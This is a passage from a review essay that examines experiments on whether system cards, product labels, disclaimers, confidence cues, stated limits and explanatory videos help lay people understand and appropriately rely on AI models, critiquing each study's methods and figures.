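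The researchers did not measure whether the card gave people more accurate beliefs. A high score meant that an email was specific to the system, took a clear position and contained varied arguments. Raters considered context, recommendation, risks, mitigations and clarity, and gave no separate mark for factual correctness. A shopper could name data theft as a risk and score well without knowing how likely it was. The two systems were also hypothetical, so they had no real error rates to compare people's beliefs with.

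The task may also have favoured the card, because it is easier to write an argument from a page that already sets out benefits, risks and measures in short phrases. Lay people used an average of 2.34 arguments with the card and 1.57 with the report. Having more arguments helps someone who wants to complain to a supermarket, but it doesn't show that they could predict when the checkout would mistake one customer for another.

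One developer found the card so simple that "there may be something missing in the big picture". Missing information is a more serious problem for AI companies than it was for Bogucka and colleagues, whose card and report had matching content. A company that reduces a 200-page system card to one page has to leave out most of its test results, and readers can't tell whether it chose which ones to omit because they were less important or because they made the company look worse.

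### Choosing among good and bad AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which users had to choose among AI systems of very different quality. The study observed what users did with information when their own earnings depended on it, whereas people can write a good email about an AI system without ever relying on it.

The design draws on the economist George Akerlof's 1970 theory of markets with hidden defects. If buyers of used cars can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), they will pay no more than an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then stop selling, which makes the average car on the market worse and lowers the price further. Disclosure can prevent this if buyers believe the information and know how to use it.

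Erlei and colleagues recruited 330 people through Prolific and did not require expertise in AI. Each person made 30 decisions: ten on whether a picture of skin showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned £0.10 for every right answer. After each decision, they learned whether the answer was right and then received a new set of ten systems.

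Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15% of the time. (One sentence in the paper implies that bad systems were wrong 15% of the time, but the payments the researchers calculated fit only the lower accuracy.) Each system had two properties that the researchers could disclose:

- Its accuracy score on a test, which was about 90% or about 65%. All good systems had the high score, but so did a third of the bad ones.
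- The quality of its training data, which determined whether it would also work on new cases. It was high for every good system and low for every bad one.

A bad system with a high score is like a model that does well on a benchmark but badly in use. Some participants saw only the systems' names (no disclosure), some also saw accuracy scores (partial disclosure), and some saw both accuracy and data quality (full disclosure). The first two groups faced markets with three, six or nine bad systems out of ten, with 50 people in each of the six combinations of disclosure and market. The full-disclosure group had 30 people, all in the market with nine bad systems.

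### Why accuracy scores helped

A low accuracy score was useful because it always meant a bad system. By avoiding low scores, users could rule out two-thirds of the bad systems without knowing anything about how AI works. A high score was less informative, and its value depended on how many bad systems were in the market:

chance that a high scorer is good = good systems ÷ (good systems + bad systems with high scores)

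In the market with six bad systems, four good systems and two bad ones had high scores, so a high scorer had a 67% chance of being good. Delegating to a randomly chosen high scorer would give the right answer 65% of the time (0.67 × 90% + 0.33 × 15%), compared with 45% for a system chosen at random from all ten. Based on earlier studies, the researchers assumed that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time. In this market, then, delegating would be more accurate than working alone if people used the scores, but less accurate if they chose a system at random.

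The table compares the accuracy that users could expect from delegating with the share of delegated decisions that went to bad systems.

| Bad systems out of ten | Expected accuracy, random choice | Expected accuracy, high scorer | Delegated to a bad system, names only | Delegated to a bad system, scores shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 32.1% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 56.6% | 34.6% |
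| 9 | 23% | 34% | 92.2% | 84.5% |

Accuracy scores also raised earnings. Compared with people who saw only names, people who saw the scores got about 1.2 more right answers per ten decisions when three systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were bad. When nine were bad, the gain was about 0.3, which could be due to chance.

Erlei and colleagues suggest that users made poorer use of the scores when bad systems were common, possibly because the choice demanded more thought. But much of the decline comes from the scores themselves. In the market with nine bad systems, three of the four high scorers were bad, so even someone who always avoided low scores would choose a bad system about 75% of the time. Users chose one 84.5% of the time, which isn't much worse. With six bad systems, users did about as well as the scores allowed. With three, they did better than if they had chosen randomly among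 the high scorers, and it isn't clear how.

Users in the worst market made a serious mistake by delegating at all. A high-scoring system there was right only about a third of the time, so most people would have done better on their own. Yet people who saw names or scores delegated about a third of their decisions. People used the scores to choose between systems, but the scores had no significant effect on how often they delegated in any of the three markets.

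The researchers also asked participants several times how many of the ten systems they thought were bad. People who saw only names guessed too high when there were three bad systems and too low when there were six or nine. Their guesses didn't improve significantly over time, although they learned after every decision whether the answer was right. This is a reason to doubt that people will correct their beliefs about AI just by using it. Similarly, in the Searchlight survey, regular chatbot users knew little more than others about how chatbots answer.

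### Why fully informed users delegated only 58% of decisions

People with full disclosure could identify the one good system in every set of ten, and usually did. Only 7.7% of the decisions they delegated went to a bad system, compared with 92.2% among people who saw only names. But they delegated just 57.7% of their decisions. Always delegating to the good system would have given them an expected 27 right answers out of 30. They averaged about five fewer, which cost each person roughly 50 pence.

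Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have overestimated their own ability, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted the AI despite the information. The researchers did not measure confidence in each decision, trust, or desire for control, so they can't say which reason mattered most.

Risk aversion, which the paper also mentions, is a poor explanation. A cautious person might prefer a certain £5 to a gamble on £10, but in this experiment the prize was the same either way, and delegating gave a much better chance of winning it. Even a very cautious person should have delegated unless they thought they were more reliable than the AI or didn't believe the information about it. In the data from all the groups, people's stated willingness to take risks didn't explain how often they delegated.

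Some decisions not to delegate may have been sensible, because a person who is right 55% of the time overall can still be almost certain that a particular hotel review is fake. Other people may have found the tasks interesting enough to give up a few pence to do them. But the group's total loss suggests that many people also made decisions themselves that the AI would have made better.

The result is evidence that people can understand information without fully using it. Everyone had passed a comprehension check on the tutorial, and the fully informed group nearly always chose the right system when they delegated. Even a system card that reported a model's accuracy perfectly might therefore leave some users relying on the model too little. The 58% figure is a rough estimate, though, because the group had only 30 people.

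The market also differs from everyday chatbot use. Participants had to accept the AI's decision without seeing it first, whereas a chatbot user can read an answer, check it and reject it. The bad systems were also unrealistically bad. A system that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 15% of the time is much worse than a coin toss, and a user who recognised one could do well by believing the opposite of its answers. Avoiding a weak chatbot would usually bring a smaller benefit. The disclosed scores and data ratings were accurate, whereas companies can choose which results to publish.

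Erlei and colleagues recommend simple, enforceable disclosure rules rather than exhaustive technical detail. Their results support this where most systems were good, but where most were bad, adding a second fact to the accuracy score made a large difference. In the market with nine bad systems, people with full disclosure got about three more right answers per ten decisions than people who saw only names, while people who saw names and accuracy scores did barely better than those who saw only names. Full disclosure gave only two facts per system, so the lesson is more about including the fact that distinguishes good systems from bad ones than about length.

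For current AI models, that fact is often how well test results carry over to ordinary use. Staufer and colleagues found little about this in the reports they examined.

### Labels modelled on energy labels

Product labels, such as the nutrition table on food or the coloured energy rating on a washing machine, give people a few facts when they are choosing what to buy. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues showed 16 people similar labels for two AI models that recognise objects in images (*Bridging the Communication Gap*, 2025). The labels were styled after the European Union's energy label and summarised how well each model performed and how much energy it used.

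Fischer and colleagues interviewed participants about the labels and then showed them other documents about one of the models, including its research paper, a Hugging Face model card and a blog article. The interviewees liked the labels' simplicity. One said the label "looks like I'm looking for a washing machine at the store", and another said it would speed up decisions. They also misunderstood parts of the labels and suggested changes. Many of their comments conflicted, with some wanting simplicity and others more detail, so the researchers recommend interactive labels that users can adapt.

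The interviews are weak evidence about the public. Eleven of the 16 participants rated themselves as engineers or experts in AI, four had used AI services, and one was a beginner. Everyone who applied had some understanding of AI. Fischer had helped propose AI labels in earlier work, and five participants had worked with at least one of the researchers. The researchers did not compare people who saw a label with people who did not, or test whether a label helped people make better choices.

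An experiment on energy use provides firmer evidence that labels affect choices. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, asked 365 people to choose between a high-performance language model and a smaller, more efficient one. Showing how much energy the models used multiplied the odds of choosing the efficient one by more than 12. For example, if 20% of people would choose the efficient model without the information (odds of 1 to 4), multiplying the odds by 12 would raise that share to 75% (odds of 3 to 1). The information influenced people's choices more than their existing attitudes to the environment did.

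The participants then used the model they had chosen. Those who had picked the efficient option were less satisfied and thought the model's quality was lower, although both options were the same model. The researchers call this a placebo effect. The expectation that a smaller model will be weaker, though usually reasonable, seems to have changed how participants judged the model.

Because people chose their own option, the two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how demanding they were. If the placebo explanation is right, however, a label can help people act on one fact while making them less accurate about another. For example, an energy rating could lead a user to choose an efficient model and then distrust its good answers. People who chose the efficient option wrote prompts similar to everyone else's, so the difference appeared in their opinions and not in how they used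 the model.

Changing a single word in guidelines for AI can change readers' opinions. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Both groups then judged three scenarios and answered questions about their attitudes to the technology.

The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change people's judgements of the scenarios, but it made them expect the AI to be easier to use and see it as more benevolent, a quality people normally look for in another person. Behaviour specifications describe models with words such as "honest" and "care", which may similarly make readers feel warmer towards a model without helping them predict what it will do.

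### Preference, speed, trust and choice

These studies measured different things, and few of them compared people's answers with facts:

| Study | Participants | Main outcomes | Facts available for checking answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisan and colleagues | 10 experts, 20 analysts | Reactions to cards | None |
| Bracamonte and colleagues | Non-experts | Answers about an AI, confidence, ease of understanding, trust | The contents of the card |
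| Bogucka and colleagues | 105 lay people, 130 professionals | Email quality, time, ease of use, preference | None used |
| Erlei and colleagues | 330 online participants | Choices, earnings, beliefs about the market | The quality of every simulated system |
| Fischer and colleagues | 16 people, mostly with AI experience | Reactions to labels | None |
| Klesel and Messer | 365 people | Choice of model, satisfaction, perceived quality | Both options were the same model |
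| Dorsch and Deroy | 478 online participants | Judgements of scenarios, attitudes | None |

Short formats usually did best on preference and ease of use. These measures matter because people are unlikely to finish a document they dislike, but a clear and pleasant card can also contain misleading facts. Speed is likewise a benefit only if people don't skip an important risk to save time. Lay people finished a minute sooner with Bogucka's card, and their emails also improved.

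Trust is the least helpful outcome, because it changed with the length of a card and with the choice between two similar words, neither of which makes an AI more accurate. Fischer's interviewees said their trust would also depend on who issued a label, though they disagreed about whether companies should certify their own models. The issuer is a more reasonable basis for trust, because an independent body has less to gain from a flattering rating than the company does. Fischer and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which trust labels for AI raised trust and another that found no evidence that they did.

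Choices are harder to dismiss as evidence because they have consequences. The accuracy scores and the energy information both changed which system people picked, and in the market experiment the new choices were measurably better. Both pieces of information were short and appeared when people were choosing, whereas a system card on a company's website is long and kept apart from that choice. But information shown during use doesn't always change behaviour, as *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* found with banners above a chat window.

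### Which studies tested a mental model

To test people's mental model of a system, researchers have to ask what they believe or predict about it and compare the answers with what the system does. Most of the studies did not do this. Bracamonte and colleagues came closer by asking factual questions about a real AI, but someone could answer such questions by copying the right line from a card and still be surprised by the AI's mistakes.

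Erlei and colleagues came closest to measuring understanding. They knew how good every system was, asked people how many of the systems were bad, and observed how people acted on their beliefs. But participants estimated the quality of a whole market of simulated systems. They didn't have to predict which skin images or loan applications a particular system would get wrong. Users of ChatGPT or Claude mostly need to know when the model is likely to be wrong, because the same model can be reliable on one question and unreliable on the next.

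None of these experiments gave lay readers a real system card for one of the most advanced models, and no published experiment appears to have done so. Bracamonte and colleagues used a real model card, but it was written before companies began publishing system cards of more than 200 pages. The cards and labels in the other experiments described hypothetical products, simulated systems or small models.

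The length of model cards is an obstacle to testing them on lay readers, but researchers could overcome it. Anthropic's card for version 5.1 takes about five hours to read. Paying 300 people to read it at the average hourly rate in Erlei's experiment (£10.56) would cost about £16,000. Such a study would show what people can learn from the whole document, but very few users would ever read all of it. The card's four-page executive summary takes about six minutes, roughly as long as Bogucka's lay participants spent reading a report and writing an email about it. An experiment with the summary would be cheap, and researchers could test readers' predictions on the model itself.

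## Experiments with warnings and stated limits

Few users will ever open a system card, but anyone who uses ChatGPT can see the warning that it can make mistakes. Short disclosures like this one appear inside a product or just before someone starts using it, so users are much less likely to miss them, but they contain very little information.

To judge a warning, researchers have to measure both over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) and under-reliance (rejecting right ones). If they counted only the wrong answers people rejected, a warning that made people reject every chatbot answer would look like a success.

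### Rejecting bad advice and losing good advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful. About 400 Americans answered two difficult questions from the US law-school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered each question on their own, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again, and they earned a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers chose the advice so that about half was bad.

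A control group saw the advice as it was. Each of the other groups saw one altered version:

- A disclaimer followed every answer. It began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- Red and pink highlighting marked words to which the model had given a low probability.
- An implicit answer gave the reasoning but left out the conclusion, so participants had to work it out themselves.

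The researchers then looked at the cases in which the advice differed from a participant's own first answer.

| Version of the advice | Law questions: good advice followed | Law questions: bad advice rejected | Jars: good advice followed | Jars: bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 91% | 15% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 91% | 22% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 93% | 23% |
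| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 67% | 43% |

For the jars, the table counts any move towards the advice as following it.

The trade-off is clearest for the implicit answer. On the jar questions, people rejected 43% of bad advice instead of 15%, but followed only 67% of good advice instead of 91%. Both changes were statistically significant. Bo and colleagues suggest that some participants did not think the advice was worth doing the arithmetic for. Highlighting produced a similar pattern on the law questions, although the drop in how often people followed good advice could be due to chance.

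Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is good:

right decisions = (share of advice that is good × share of good advice followed) + (share of advice that is bad × share of bad advice rejected)

If half of the advice about the jars is good, people make the right decision 53% of the time with the plain version and 55% with the implicit version. If 90% of the advice is good, they do so 83% of the time with the plain version and 65% with the implicit version. The implicit version stops helping once more than about 54% of the advice is good.

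This calculation assumes that people would treat more reliable advice the same way, and that following bad advice and ignoring good advice are equally harmful. On a question about a drug dose, following one bad answer may be worse than ignoring several good ones. But if a chatbot is usually right, making people more cautious about everything it tells them can easily do more harm than good.

The disclaimer had a better result. On the law questions, people who saw it rejected more bad advice and followed slightly more good advice. The ratio of the share of good advice followed to the share of bad advice followed rose from 1.17 to 1.62. This was the only statistically significant rise among the 12 comparisons of this ratio. Even if none of the measures had worked, 12 independent comparisons would have had a 46% chance of producing at least one such result (1 − 0.95¹²). The comparisons overlap,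 so this figure is only a rough guide, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment before relying on the disclaimer.

None of the three measures significantly improved people's final answers. Participants also did not seem to notice when they had misjudged the advice. On the law questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice.

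### Do disclaimers create overconfidence?

Other tests of general warnings have been less encouraging. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to AI output and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In a randomized trial with medical students, for example, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much they followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

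In another experiment in the review, researchers tried to discredit AI as a source before participants read false claims that AI had generated. Participants became more sceptical of AI in general, but the false claims did not influence them significantly less. Similarly, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) found that putting an AI label on a message about public policy did not significantly change how persuasive it was among 1,601 Americans.

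Todkar (2026) claims in the subtitle of *The Transparency Trap* that AI disclaimers "create overconfidence in high-stakes decisions". Todkar suggests that some users take a disclaimer as a sign that the system is honest and aware of its limits, and so trust it more.

Todkar tested disclaimers by asking 52 people to rate short paragraphs of advice in three categories: finance, medicine and AI-generated information. Each paragraph had no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. Participants rated how much they trusted the paragraph, how likely it was to be correct, and how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The final data contained 378 sets of ratings.

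Todkar could not test for overconfidence, which would have required comparing the ratings with each paragraph's accuracy. The paragraphs contained general information, and the study did not measure their accuracy. An average trust rating of 3.94 out of 5 may therefore be too high, too low or about right.

Supporting the word "create" requires comparing people who saw a disclaimer with people who did not. Todkar collected the data for this comparison, since 99 of the 378 sets of ratings were for paragraphs without a disclaimer. But the paper compares trust between subjects, and between paragraphs with and without persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend", and never between paragraphs with and without a disclaimer.

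The paper compares types of disclaimer on only one outcome, which is how much people thought the disclaimer had influenced them. Placement had no significant effect on this. Even when there was no disclaimer, people reported that it had a moderate influence, rating it 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 when there was one. We can therefore learn little from these ratings about how disclaimers work.

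The evidence that disclaimers raised trust comes from open-ended comments, such as one participant's remark that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. These comments show that some people can interpret a disclaimer this way, which is worth testing, but not that disclaimers make people in general trust the AI more. The study's design therefore does not support its title. Todkar calls the study exploratory and recommends a larger sample and behavioural measures.

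### What people say about checking and what they do

Disclaimers often tell people to check an answer, and many people say they already do. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and 2% said it never does. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked at least some of the time.

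Many of them checked because they knew AI made mistakes or had seen it make one. Others checked when the subject was important, when a mistake could embarrass them, or when an answer looked suspicious. A quarter mentioned comparing the answer with other sources. People who didn't check said they trusted the AI, used it only for unimportant things, or thought checking would defeat the purpose of using it to save time. One checked at first but stopped after coming to trust the answers.

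The survey also asked people to mark which words in sample disclosures they liked or found helpful, and which they disliked or found unhelpful. They preferred instructions such as "double-check for accuracy" and "verify results" to statements such as "AI can make mistakes". They also liked hearing that they could report errors and that AI was "constantly improving".

Kelley and colleagues, who work at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, recommend that companies avoid repeating vague warnings, give clear advice on how to check answers, and describe how their models are improving. The advice on checking would fill a gap in people's knowledge, since some respondents asked how they were supposed to check, and one asked, "What categories are more reliable?" Telling people that models are improving is less useful, because it doesn't help a user decide whether to believe a given answer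 and may make a product seem more reliable than it is.

The survey measured stated preferences and did not test whether any of the wordings made people check more. The disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' experiment told people to verify the advice and had some effect on one task, while the warning in the trial with medical students said only that ChatGPT could make mistakes and had no effect. This fits the preferences in the survey, but the two experiments had different participants and tasks, so we can't attribute the difference in effect to the wording. To find out whether the wording matters, researchers would have to show users different wordings at random and record what they did next.

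Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded what people did but did not test a warning. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and it was right for three questions chosen at random and wrong for the other three. Participants could ask the chatbot more, press a web search button or use any other source, while a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

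Most people either opened websites other than AI tools for all six questions (82 people) or never opened any (63). Only 54 opened them for some questions but not others. The chatbot's accuracy had no measurable effect on whether people opened a website. They were less likely to open one if they trusted chatbots more, and more likely if they thought the question was difficult for the chatbot.

The logs are consistent with what people told Kelley and colleagues, since 68% of the participants opened an ordinary website at least once. The experiment probably encouraged checking, because participants earned money for right answers, had a search button on the page, and knew that the extension was recording them. But the logs give reason to doubt that people can save their checks for suspicious answers. If participants could recognise wrong answers by reading them, they should have checked those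 more often.

Checking didn't always help, either. Opening ordinary websites was not associated with more correct answers, perhaps because Yazan and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions on which online sources conflict. Consulting a second AI tool was associated with more correct answers overall, but the link was statistically significant only on questions the first chatbot had answered correctly. So the second tool may have reassured people about correct answers more than it helped them catch wrong ones.

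### What models know and what users think they know

A general warning is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help people decide which ones to check. A chatbot could instead show a confidence level for each answer. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, such indicators were users' largest unmet demand.

In an early experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had people answer medical questions with a search engine built on a language model. Some of its wrong answers included expressions of uncertainty, either in the first person or in impersonal language. According to Yazan and colleagues, people with access to the AI consulted other sources less and did worse than people without it. Searching the web reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, but not enough to match the people without it.

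An expression of doubt is useful only if the model is more often wrong when it sounds unsure. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; journal publication 2025) tested whether a model's confidence predicts its accuracy and whether its answers convey that confidence to users. The study used multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and trivia questions with a version of GPT-4o.

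A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the researchers used these probabilities to measure the model's confidence. If a model gives option C a probability of 0.46 and the other three options less, it answers C with 46% confidence. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Users normally don't see these numbers. The participants saw only the answer and an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

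To see how closely confidence matched accuracy, the researchers sorted answers into groups with similar confidence and calculated:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

Suppose someone gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being correct, and 60% of them are. The same person gives 40 other answers a 50% chance, and half of them are correct. Weighting each group's gap by its share of the 100 answers gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18 points.

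The researchers also measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. The rate was 75% to 78% for the models' internal confidence, but only 59% to 60% for the estimates of people who read the models' explanations. The internal confidence was therefore a useful guide to which answers were doubtful, but readers got very little of that information from the explanations.

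People were also too confident on the multiple-choice questions, but the size of this error is partly due to the researchers selecting questions across a broad range of confidence levels, so that GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of them and PaLM 2 on 50%. Someone with a realistic view of a model's usual accuracy could overestimate its accuracy on such a set. This objection does not affect the finding that people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

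In a second round of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were least confident in answers that began with "I am not sure", more confident in those that began with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began with "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A company that wants users to have realistic expectations therefore has to consider the length of its chatbot's answers as well as any warning underneath them.

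The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence. They had shown the wordings regardless of that confidence, so they kept only the cases in which the two happened to match. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation built from real judgements, because no participant used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence.

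For the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answers. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make these answers more accurate, because most participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look it up or ask an expert.

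The form of a confidence cue also matters. Bo and colleagues' highlighting also used the model's probabilities, but for individual words in an answer. A word like "big" can have a low probability because "large" would fit too, even when the model gives the fact itself a high probability. Participants who saw the highlighting did not know how it worked, and they rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did. A statement about whether the answer is correct is more useful to users than highlighting of uncertain words.

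### Stating limits before people start

A company can also tell users where a system tends to fail, as a good model card does. Blanchard and colleagues consider this more promising than a general warning. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues (2023) in which descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people notice its errors in three kinds of task.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested a stated limit with 418 UK adults. The sample matched the population by sex, age and region, though two-thirds had a degree. Participants judged an AI that examines pictures of skin lesions for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. For each picture, they saw a melanoma score, a reliability score based on how closely the picture resembled the AI's training data, and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction.

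Everyone received a long briefing on medical AI, the signs of skin cancer, the display and the system's overall accuracy. The researchers then varied one part of the introduction at random:

| Introduction | Examples and limits |
|---|---|
| Low information | No examples |
| Positive examples | Two confident predictions |
| Negative examples | Two unconfident predictions |
| Full disclosure | One confident and one unconfident prediction |
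| Limits | The same as full disclosure, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction |

Each person then judged 15 predictions from one of five sets of cases, rating their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy from 0 to 100. The trust and trustworthiness ratings were so closely correlated (0.93) that the researchers combined them. Participants also completed a 30-item questionnaire about their trust in the system as a whole.

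The researchers measured calibration by how far each person's ratings were from the AI's performance. They used six benchmarks for that performance, including the AI's overall accuracy and several measures of how it did on the 15 cases the person saw. The choice of benchmark can determine whether a change in trust counts as an improvement. Suppose the AI judges 12 of 15 pictures correctly (80% accuracy) but finds only three of the five melanomas among them (60% recall). If someone's trust rises from 70 to 76, it moves closer to the AI's accuracy but further from its recall.

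### How consistent the effect of stated limits was

People who had seen the limits trusted the predictions about 6 points more than the low-information group did, and estimated the AI's accuracy about 6 points higher, even though they had just learned how easily a change in a picture could mislead it. They had noticed this information, since they scored higher than the other groups on questions that checked whether people had taken it in.

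Only the limits introduction led to a statistically significant increase in trust over the low-information group. Trust was also about 3 points higher after positive examples and about 4 points higher after negative examples or full disclosure, but these differences were not statistically significant. The limits group had received the most information, so part of its higher trust may have come from the amount of information rather than the stated limits.

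The best test of the stated limit is a comparison with full disclosure, because the two introductions differed only in the demonstration with altered pictures. Their results did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that stating the limit had an effect of its own. Candour may have made the system seem more trustworthy, as Todkar suggests, or the examples may have made the display easier to understand.

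The results for calibration were also inconsistent. The limits and low-information groups differed significantly on three of the six benchmarks for trust and on four of the six for estimated accuracy. On the general trust questionnaire, no difference remained after the researchers controlled for factors such as people's existing tendency to trust AI. Ventura and colleagues had predicted that stated limits would produce the best calibration, and they consider this only partly confirmed. A company could make the same introduction look much more successful by citing only the most favourable benchmark.

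### Why the cases explained more than the introduction

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people met influenced them more than what they had been told beforehand. They base this on how much of the variation between people each factor explained:

| Outcome | Explained by the set of cases | Added by the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Trust ratings | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Accuracy estimates | 6.8% | 5.0% |
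| Distance of trust from the benchmarks (average) | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Distance of accuracy estimates from the benchmarks (average) | 33.1% | 3.1% |

For the distances, the cases explained about ten times as much variation as the introduction did. But much of this difference may come from the measure itself, because most of the benchmarks depended on the cases. If everyone gave a trust rating of 70, and the AI was right 73% of the time in one set of cases and 93% in another, people would be off by 3 points with the first set and 23 with the second. The set of cases would then explain all of the variation in the distances, even though it hadn't affected anyone's rating.

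The ratings allow a fairer comparison than the calibration figures because they do not include the benchmark. The cases explained slightly more of the difference in ratings between people than the introduction did, but neither explained much. Experience therefore mattered more than advance information in this study, but by much less than the calibration figures suggest.

Participants saw the pictures, scores and maps, but never learned whether a prediction was correct. They could become wary when the reliability score was low or the map highlighted the wrong area, but they could not count the AI's mistakes. This may be why the researchers found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases. Improvement was also hard to measure, because the statistical models of calibration over time did not give reliable results.

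Feedback might not have corrected people's beliefs, since it did not in Erlei and colleagues' market experiment. But the systems in that experiment changed after every decision, while a chatbot user can learn about the same model for months. In a stronger test of learning from experience, researchers would keep the AI the same, tell participants when it was wrong, and ask them to predict its next mistake.

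## Experiments with explanations and hands-on teaching

Warnings tell users that a chatbot can be wrong without explaining why. Companies' explanatory posts go further by describing how models work, or how the company trains and tests them. Ranney and Clark found that a short explanation of how global warming works could slightly shift people's beliefs about it. Researchers have since tried explaining AI through videos, homework and school lessons, and some measured what people then did with a chatbot's answers.

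### Machines, tools or companions

For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025), the researchers made three videos about language models, each under five minutes long. The videos shared a narrator, a style and much of their structure, but presented the models differently:

- The machine video explained that a model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Given "My favorite summer activity is going to the", it assigns a probability to every word it knows and picks one of the likeliest, such as "beach" or "mountains".
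- The tool video listed uses, such as summarizing text, and gave advice on how to word a request.
- The companion video compared talking to a model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you" and called models "social and intelligent beings".

In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 US adults with little knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or no video. Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 mental activities, such as remembering things or having intentions, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly).

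| Mental capacities | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as holding beliefs | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the overall rating by 0.36 points, or 6% of the scale. The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the video mentioned, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard. But the effect is small for a video that describes a chatbot as a caring friend. Most viewers still gave low ratings for emotional capacities.

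The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings, and Chen and colleagues did not test why. One likely reason is that the ratings had little room to fall, since people who saw no video gave an average of only 2.44. This can't explain the cognitive ratings, which were well above the bottom of the scale, but an accurate explanation needn't lower those. Language models can do calculations, and whether they "know" things depends partly on what the word means. The machine video also used phrases such as "pay attention" to describe how a model handles context, which may have made the model seem less mechanical.

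People who watched any of the three videos were more confident in their ratings than people who watched none (4.95 compared with 4.47), although only the companion video changed the ratings themselves. The machine video also made people feel more positive about language models (4.98, compared with 4.48 for people who watched no video). A company that explains next-word prediction could therefore gain goodwill and make readers more confident in their opinions without making those opinions more accurate.

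More than nine in ten participants had at least a bachelor's degree. People with less schooling might learn more from such a video, or find it harder to follow.

### Whether the videos changed reliance

In August 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. The companion video again raised belief in mental capacities. Participants also answered eight difficult questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Each question appeared with an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system.

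Theta chose the right option half of the time. Half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones contained a contradiction. For example, one answer first said that diving at Port Royal was possible, then mentioned a complete ban on it. Chen and colleagues measured reliance as the share of questions on which a participant chose the same option as Theta.

Overall reliance was between 74% and 77% in all four groups, with no significant differences. People agreed with Theta at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right. On average, they answered slightly under half of the questions correctly, no better than guessing between the two options.

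The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. People who watched it agreed with 57% of the inconsistent answers, compared with 62% across all four groups, and with 87% of the consistent answers, compared with 85% overall. The explanation seems to have made people more alert to contradictions without making them more sceptical in general.

This alertness could not improve their scores much, because half of the inconsistent answers still recommended the right option, so rejecting them all was no more accurate than accepting them all. Contradictions are probably a better sign of error in ordinary chats, where noticing them could be useful. But many false answers are consistent, and the video did not make people warier of those. Its script covered how a model picks words but left out that the result may be false.

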